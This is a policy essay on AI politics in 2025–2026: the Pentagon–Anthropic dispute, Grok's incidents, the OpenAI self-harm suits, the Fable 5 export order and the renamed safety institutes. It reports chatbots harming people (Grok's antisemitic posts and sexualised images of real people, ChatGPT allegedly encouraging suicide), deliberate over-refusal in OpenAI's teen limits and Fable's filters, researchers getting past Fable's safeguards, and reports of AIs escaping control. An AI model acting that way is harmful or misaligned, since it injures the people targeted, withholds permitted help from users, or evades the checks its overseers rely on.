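Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The California ruling describes that deal only through an internal memo by Amodei, published by The Information. He wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. If the layer includes filters that can block requests, it could restrict the military more directly than Anthropic's contract terms did.

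Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts by early July. Companies that have signed since then have presumably accepted it, unless they obtained an exception. GSA's first draft clause for civilian agencies had contained a similar licence. Once a company accepts such language, its usage policy no longer prevents lawful uses, but the model's training is unchanged, so it may still decline some lawful requests.

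Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' sales teams and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

### Policy or price?

Anthropic made its main concessions in contract talks before Trump's post, so the post cannot have caused them. Wanting to keep a large customer is enough to explain them. After the post, Anthropic kept the two limits that had provoked the attack. It was still exchanging draft contract language with Michael on 4 March and may have offered softer wording, but no agreement followed.

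The Pentagon didn't change its position either, and continued to demand "all lawful uses", as it had in the autumn. On 6 June the administration issued a memorandum that bars the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Anthropic's concern, however, was surveillance that the law still permits. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Small Wars Journal notes that it prohibits AI-enabled censorship and ideological bias too, though with weak enforcement.

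The dispute made Anthropic's policy far more expensive to keep. The company estimated that the full penalties would eliminate 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had an interest in making the damage look large, and the government pointed out that its revenue grew in the spring. Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

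How much of this loss came from the framing is harder to establish. In an ordinary contract dispute, Anthropic would have lost one customer. A disagreement about autonomous weapons gave the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude, but the accusation that the whole company was radical and unpatriotic did. The framing therefore helped to justify a ban that went far beyond the disputed uses. But Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies at the February meeting, where, by Heck's account, he praised Claude and spoke of vendors and vetoes. The ban could have started as a way to pressure Anthropic in negotiations, with "woke" added when it was announced.

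The framing also hurt the government, because the posts helped Anthropic win in California. Anthropic would have found it much harder to sue if officials had quietly let the contract lapse.

Lin thought the posts were meant partly as a warning to other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Both groups wanted Anthropic to win, and neither identified a company that had dropped a usage limit or retrained a model as a result. Still, a supplier deciding whether to put such a limit in its next federal contract would have to consider the risk of losing more than that contract.

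## Pressure for stricter refusals, 2025–2026

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on its model. In the same period, other officials, some in the same administration, complained that chatbots too often complied with harmful requests. These complaints are a useful comparison with the "woke AI" cases.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

By mid-2025 Elon Musk had accused his own chatbot, Grok, of "parroting legacy media". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how Musk asked X users in June for "politically incorrect" but true statements to train Grok on. Some of what they sent was plainly false, such as a claim that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

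On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company changed Grok's system prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new answers. The New York Times measured the shift by asking Grok the same set of questions repeatedly. By 11 July, according to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on topics such as abortion.

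Late on 7 July, xAI updated the software that connects Grok to X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, by the company's account, the update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. During that time Grok recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Senators wrote in a letter that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*, 2025). Grok also wrote rape fantasies about an X user and gave advice on breaking into his home.

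xAI switched off Grok's replies on the afternoon of 8 July, deleted some of the posts and later apologised. Its engineers then tested the old instructions to find out which had done the damage, and blamed three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. If a thread was already hateful, Grok joined in when it should have refused.

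This is the most direct evidence that opposition to "woke AI" weakened a chatbot's refusals, because the company blamed an instruction about political correctness. But the other two instructions had no political content, and copying a bigot's tone would be dangerous whatever the politics. Grok told users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

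xAI's leaders also disagreed about the cause. In August Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the posts were "a bug, plain and simple" and did not stem from the underlying model, according to Jewish Insider. A month earlier Musk had said that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Maginative quotes the post. Both could be partly right, since an instruction can only bring out something the model is able to write. But Lim's version made the fault sound much easier to fix.

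xAI did not give up its approach. A week after the posts, it told Grok 4 to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, a change that Willison (2025) picked out from the published prompt. The prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

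### How each side described the posts

Politicians from both parties condemned the posts, though far more Democrats than Republicans. Don Bacon of Nebraska was the only Republican among the 20 House members who signed the letter in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). The signers asked why anyone should blame weak moderation alone when Grok produced Nazi ideology as soon as xAI removed certain filters. Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, led another letter. House members from both parties also signed it, according to Latin Times (2025). Its signers criticised xAI's testing and distinguished protecting free speech from promoting "virulent anti-Jewish rhetoric".

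The parties disagreed about how to respond. Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. A group of Jewish House Democrats objected that the military would depend on "an unaccountable CEO with clear extremist predilections". Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, questioned the award in September, and her office republished an article headlined *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (Office of Sen. Warren, 2025). Some of this was culture-war framing from the left, because it shifted the blame from Grok's instructions to Musk's politics. But the Democrats also had a practical point that if Musk could change Grok's answers overnight, the Pentagon needed to know whether he could change the military's version too.

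Musk presented the episode as a problem of balance, writing on 12 July that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". President Trump's order against "woke AI" followed on 23 July, and none of the three incidents it cited involved Grok. The order's ban on encoding partisan judgments would seem to cover Grok's old instructions too, since they told it to be "maximally based". The White House may have drafted the order before the posts appeared, but it had two weeks afterward to revise it.

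### Sexualised images of real people

Grok's next major failure harmed identifiable people. In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Some of the photographs showed children. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images AI Forensics examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those images showed people who appeared to be women.

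xAI first limited who could make the pictures. On 9 January it stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who did not pay, although anyone could still use the editing button on X or the separate Grok app. A paywall is not a refusal, since Grok would still undress a stranger for a subscriber. On 14 January xAI said that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Some users could still get such pictures afterwards, and people were still making them with Grok in June.

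| Government | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Suspended access on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X announced new safeguards |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | No finding by mid-October |
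| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk did not attend a hearing in April; the investigation continued |
| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| California | Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened an investigation on 14 January | No result announced in the months that followed |

The three Asian governments got results fastest because they cut off the product and bargained over its return. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, started quickly but has been slow to finish. Ofcom (2026) called X's new limits "a welcome development" and kept its case open. By October it had narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

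In February, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The Act deals mainly with what people encounter on a platform, so Ofcom is examining how X protected its users rather than what Grok should refuse to draw. The government also brought into force an offence of creating such images with AI. Parliament had passed that law before the scandal, so the scandal explains only why it took effect when it did. In the United States, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 with support from both parties. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

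Party politics entered the dispute mainly when a government threatened X. After Keir Starmer, Britain's Labour prime minister, said a ban on X was possible, Musk accused his government of wanting "any excuse for censorship", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in Congress, called for sanctions against Britain. Neither argued that Grok should make the pictures. In Canada, a Conservative MP proposed the amendment that extended a criminal bill to AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. Jewish Insider reports that the six US senators who wrote to the Pentagon about Grok's record were all Democrats.

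*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes Grok as an "anti-woke" novelty that turned into a scandal. Although that description suggests a political cause, the link is much weaker than it was in July, because no known instruction about political correctness produced these images and a company selling an image tool has commercial reasons to restrict it as little as possible.

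### Lawsuits over children and self-harm

Unlike Grok's public posts, the conversations behind the complaints against OpenAI were private. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer hundreds of messages later. A test using single questions would miss that failure.

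OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those under 18. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in creative writing, though adults could still get help with a story that depicted a suicide. If the system was unsure of someone's age, it would apply the stricter rules.

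OpenAI's limits for teenagers are a deliberate form of over-refusal. A 17-year-old who wants to write a story about a friend's death may have no bad purpose, and an adult mistaken for a teenager loses help that OpenAI's own rules allow. Altman conceded in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it worse for many users without such problems, and said it would relax some limits for adults.

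Florida's attorney general, the Republican James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, by Tech Policy Press (2026), reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". More than a dozen private suits are also pending.

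OpenAI announced restrictions the autumn before these suits, so the suits cannot have caused them. The parents' suit and the publicity it attracted very probably did. Democratic officials were also pressing the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it in September 2025 about children's safety. The next month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

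The states' suits have a firmer basis than Andrew Bailey's complaint over the ranking of presidents, because a court can compare a promise of safety with what happened to a user. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told officials not to propose overriding the states' child-safety protections.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration demanded stricter refusals. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version, including its own non-citizen employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from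 everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive phoned the treasury secretary about the researchers' findings. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the White House had first asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic disputed parts of the administration's account.

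Fable already refused many requests. Anthropic's filters block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. The company calls this last group a "safety margin" because someone who gets past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. It made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

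Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had reached only this margin. It tested eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones, and all could reproduce the most serious result in the report. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. The administration still had some reason to worry. On the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic said nobody had yet found one.

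The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June. *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

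By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The government had cut off Fable, and it came back after Anthropic changed the filter in response. No "woke AI" complaint has such a clear record of officials making a chatbot refuse more or less.

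### Two demands from one administration

The order can be reconciled with the Pentagon's position because a government can want few limits on its own use and strict limits on everyone else's. In February the Pentagon objected to a company restricting the military's lawful uses, and in June the Commerce Department objected that foreigners and criminals might evade a company's restrictions. In both disputes, officials wanted the final decision about which limits were acceptable.

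The June order was still a sharp change of policy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts it with the administration's earlier boasts about removing constraints on AI developers, and calls its breadth unprecedented. The likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Because the order was secret, other developers could not learn what standard Fable had failed to meet. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

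In public, officials cited concerns about cyberattacks, not Anthropic's politics. Some observers suspected them of continuing the Pentagon's quarrel, but the quick reversal is evidence against that. So is the White House's effort soon afterward to limit OpenAI's new models as well, reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026).

Anthropic also responded differently. It had kept its two military limits despite serious consequences, but it changed Fable's filter in under three weeks. Losing every customer for its best model was a greater threat than losing the Pentagon's business, and a stricter filter did not conflict with the company's stated beliefs.

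### Does severity or framing explain the difference?

| Failure | First change to the product | Who pressed for action | Government result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | About two days | Mainly Republicans | Cited in the 2025 purchasing order |
| Alexa's answers on Harris, 2024 | Two hours | Republicans, after the fix | No new rule |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | 16 hours | Both parties, mostly Democrats | No new US rule |
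| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | About two weeks | Several governments; Democrats in the US | Temporary bans, investigations, a privacy ruling |
| ChatGPT and self-harm, 2025–2026 | About a month after the parents' suit | Both parties | A California law; state suits |
| Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | Under three weeks | A Republican administration | Export controls, later lifted |

Companies acted fastest when everyone could see the fault and the company could switch off the feature responsible. Amazon and Google reacted to embarrassing answers and pictures faster than xAI reacted to sexualised images of children, so severity does not explain the speed of the response. It also mattered whether the owner thought there was a fault, and Musk was still joking about the bikini pictures in early January.

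The severity of the harm better explains why pressure for stricter refusals had support across parties and legal force. A child in a sexualised picture is an identifiable victim, and most countries already had laws that applied. A user who could not get a poem about Trump had a fair complaint but no comparable injury.

Severity cannot explain everything that governments did. Grok's praise for Hitler was worse than an AI-generated image of a female pope, yet a presidential order cited the pope, while Grok's maker won a defence contract. The contract was probably in preparation before Grok's posts, but the posts did not stop it. Framing seems to have influenced which failures the White House treated as evidence of a general problem. The Fable order shows that officials can also act on a belief that a danger is severe before anyone has established how severe it is.

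Severity and framing are also hard to separate because "child safety" is itself a frame. Like "woke AI", it identifies a victim, a culprit and a remedy. Republicans and Democrats both accept this frame, so a company that cites child safety when it adds refusals risks annoying its users but is unlikely to antagonize either party.

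## Political attacks on AI safety work, 2025–2026

Child safety kept its support in both parties, but in early 2025 the Trump administration turned against the phrase "AI safety". The phrase covers a range of work, including studies of whether AI systems treat groups of people fairly and tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It also covers alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and within ethical limits. Critics of "woke AI" objected mainly to the work on fairness and misinformation, but an official who attacks "safety" in general can discredit all of this work.

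### Vance's speech and the British institute

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and named the removal of ideological bias as one of four priorities (Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025). His best-known line was that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), which praised the speech from a right-wing perspective, quoted that remark.

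Fortune (2025) reported that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse.

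Kyle's two explanations for the new name do not fit together well. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name better described what the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations", which implies that something had changed. eWeek noted that the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, so its stated remit did narrow. Kyle said other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

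The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes an objection from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. UKAuthority quotes a critic who cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. Kyle cited the same report for its warning that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

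American arguments about chatbots and free speech may have influenced Kyle's wording. The institute was not known for policing speech, so his promise not to focus on it was probably meant to reassure people who suspected otherwise. But Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic. Officials could hardly have arranged these in the three days after Vance's speech, so the speech is unlikely to have caused the change by itself.

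### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Axios (2025) reported that the institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit.

In March 2025 NIST rewrote its agreement with the outside scientists who work with the institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, describes how NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST also dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content from the agreement. The new text shows what officials wanted to encourage, but it doesn't show that any experiment stopped.

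On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" used "under the guise of national security". The charge was odd because the institute worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to make a company change its chatbot.

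The following month, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its main guide to AI risk, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The guide is voluntary and applies to organisations of any kind. Its web version now shows the original text below a notice that a revision is in progress. NIST still listed the task in a March 2026 presentation (NIST (2026)).

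NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of an advisory consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In May 2026, NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

### The testing that continued

| Body | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Bias, as a focus | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; risks from models themselves | A team on criminal misuse |
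| American institute | "Safety" in its name; "AI fairness" in its partner agreement | Voluntary testing agreements; work on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| NIST's consortium | "Safety" in its name | Groups on bias in generative tools and on chemical and biological security | A focus on innovation and adoption |

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* mentions the consortium's groups and notes that NIST has published hardly anything about what the consortium does, so it is hard to tell whether the group on bias produces anything.

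Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the American institute mattered. FedScoop judged in June 2025 that its main role was "more or less the same", and an advocacy group took a similar view. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the survival of its core mission to support from both parties. But Carvao (2025) thought the focus had moved from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

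The testing record supports FedScoop's account. CyberScoop describes CAISI as a "key hub" that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for hacking skills and for whether they could help with biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. The British institute still tests models before and after release, according to the OECD, and one of its researchers was trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards on the day Anthropic released the model.

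Tests of this kind look for harmful compliance, and they continued after the renamings. Work on fairness fared worse, especially in Britain. This should trouble people who complain that chatbots are slanted, because testing whether a model refuses one side more than the other is research on bias. American officials evidently still want some of this research, since NIST's 2026 presentation lists evaluations of Chinese models for Communist Party "talking points and censorship".

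### Censorship and progressive ideology

The House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, had connected safety work with censorship before Lutnick did. Its 2024 report accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress speech. A later Senate Commerce Committee report urged Congress to pass protections against CAISI "curtailing" speech before considering any new AI regulation.

These critics can point to the Biden-era documents. NIST's framework lists fairness, with "harmful biases managed", among the traits of trustworthy AI systems, alongside safety and security. It also discusses social responsibility and sustainability. A reader who doesn't trust officials to decide what counts as misinformation or harmful bias has a fair reason to oppose their influence over chatbots. President Trump put the complaint more crudely, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy"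 in AI models, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

But a voluntary guide that advises companies to manage bias is very different from an order to suppress an opinion. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative legal group, sought stronger evidence. ADF (2025) asked NIST for the institute's messages to consortium members that contained "misinformation" or "harmful bias", or that used "bias" in the same paragraph as words such as "model". Engineers use "bias" for any systematic error, so the search would also return a lot of ordinary technical correspondence.

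A Brookings commentary turned the accusation back on the White House, arguing that its own instructions sounded like top-down censorship. That charge is too strong for the framework, since a government may edit its own advice. It better describes the purchasing rules, which give companies a financial reason to change what their models write.

The charge of progressive ideology is weakest against the work that most concerns governments. Testing whether a model will help make a nerve agent is not obviously partisan, and Lutnick himself told CAISI to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

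### Effective altruism and the critics on the left

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Pete Hegseth used the term to attack Anthropic in his February 2026 post, but criticism of the movement had come from the left first. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued in 2022 that the movement was promoting a dangerous version of AI safety.

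Both had some evidence. Donors from the movement paid for much of the early alignment research, and some of Anthropic's first investors had ties to it. A small group of like-minded funders can influence which dangers researchers study and which they neglect. But the source of the funding does not make the findings wrong, and people with no connection to the movement have reached similar conclusions. The Trump administration now tests for some of the same dangers.

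Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender were also critics who saw talk of extinction as a distraction. In 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, they replied that concern about hypothetical future minds drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. The British renaming is decent evidence for their view, since the government kept its focus on catastrophic risks and dropped its focus on bias. But Kyle didn't have to choose between them, since the International AI Safety Report covers both and the institute could have done the same.

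The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the British change for a different reason. It disliked the new partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory, warned that advanced models bring their own security weaknesses into military systems, and wanted more scrutiny of AI in defence.

### Rules that protect large companies

In Paris, Vance also suggested that safety rules might serve the companies requesting them. All Global News' *JD Vance on AI* quotes his advice that when a "massive incumbent" asks for regulation, officials should ask whom it would benefit. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) applied the argument to Anthropic, which she said needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate.

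This accusation deserves the most attention because it doesn't require a plot or a particular ideology. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that happens to help it. If a law made every developer spend $5 million on testing, for example, Anthropic would barely notice the cost, but a small competitor could go out of business.

Legislators can deal with much of the problem by exempting small developers or paying for the tests themselves. Anthropic's conduct is also hard to explain by profit alone, since it kept two limits on military use at a potential cost of billions of dollars. The argument is a good reason to inspect the details of a proposed law, but not to dismiss alignment research, which could be sound even if every company that paid for it hoped to gain.

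### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026).

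The posts drew more than 100 million views within days. They also united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

Two days after the resignation, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, cast doubt on Coxon's story. Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that on 16 September Sacks, a Trump adviser, suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated" and described the alarm as a ploy by the industry's major players.

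Amodei's agreement with a man who had just condemned his company could look like evidence for Sacks's claim, but it is also what one would expect from an executive who had been warning about AI for years. People who resign in protest often choose their moment and tell journalists or politicians beforehand, and a carefully timed warning can still be true. To support the more serious version of his claim, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic or another company had arranged the resignation for commercial gain.

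He treated the warning as a business strategy, much as Vance had done in Paris with requests for regulation, and his accusation had little to do with "woke AI". By then, officials who disliked safety rules could argue against them without relying on any chatbot's politics.

Later that September, Trump moved away from outright dismissal and asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The article attributes the request to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so Coxon's posts were probably not the main cause.

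### The parties before and after the elections

Republicans were already divided over AI regulation before Coxon resigned. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after Marsha Blackburn turned against it. Two months later the conservative Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of the most advanced models. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. That same month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law. Blackburn had also accused Google of bias against conservatives, so a politician could attack slanted chatbots and still want stronger safety rules.

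Democrats disagreed among themselves too. Jared Polis had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws while others in his party were writing those laws. In September 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement in Congress on what to do. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that only a few senators were still trying to act before the elections.

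Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not decide many votes, but thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. The Republican Congress had declined to restrict AI, and Democrats planned a "flood" of bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

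Trump can veto those bills, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even then, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted. The Republicans who already want mandatory testing could therefore have more influence in the minority than they had in the majority. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hoped that the need for Republican votes would force a compromise on lighter rules.

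### Standing, money, staff and influence

Officials' opinion of AI safety work fell in 2025, and disputes over speech contributed. Lutnick gave "censorship" as a reason for renaming the institute, and NIST asked its partners to reduce "ideological bias". Vance's wish for faster growth and less regulation would probably have hurt the institute anyway. The decline later partly reversed. By July 2026, according to CyberScoop, the White House had made the renamed institute, CAISI, one of its main means of judging new models.

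The funding evidence suggests neglect more than punishment. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, ABC News reports. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024, when the institute was new, so the figure does not show a cut. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and the White House's science adviser has agreed that more resources would help.

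CAISI has had more obvious trouble keeping staff. In February 2025 the administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, but the firings also hit many agencies across the government that had nothing to do with AI. The institute's first director left that month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

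In April 2026 the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI and removed him within days (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Trump had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products two months earlier, so the researcher's time at the company may have counted against him, though the timing alone can't prove it. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July. In November CAISI, which had been renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director.

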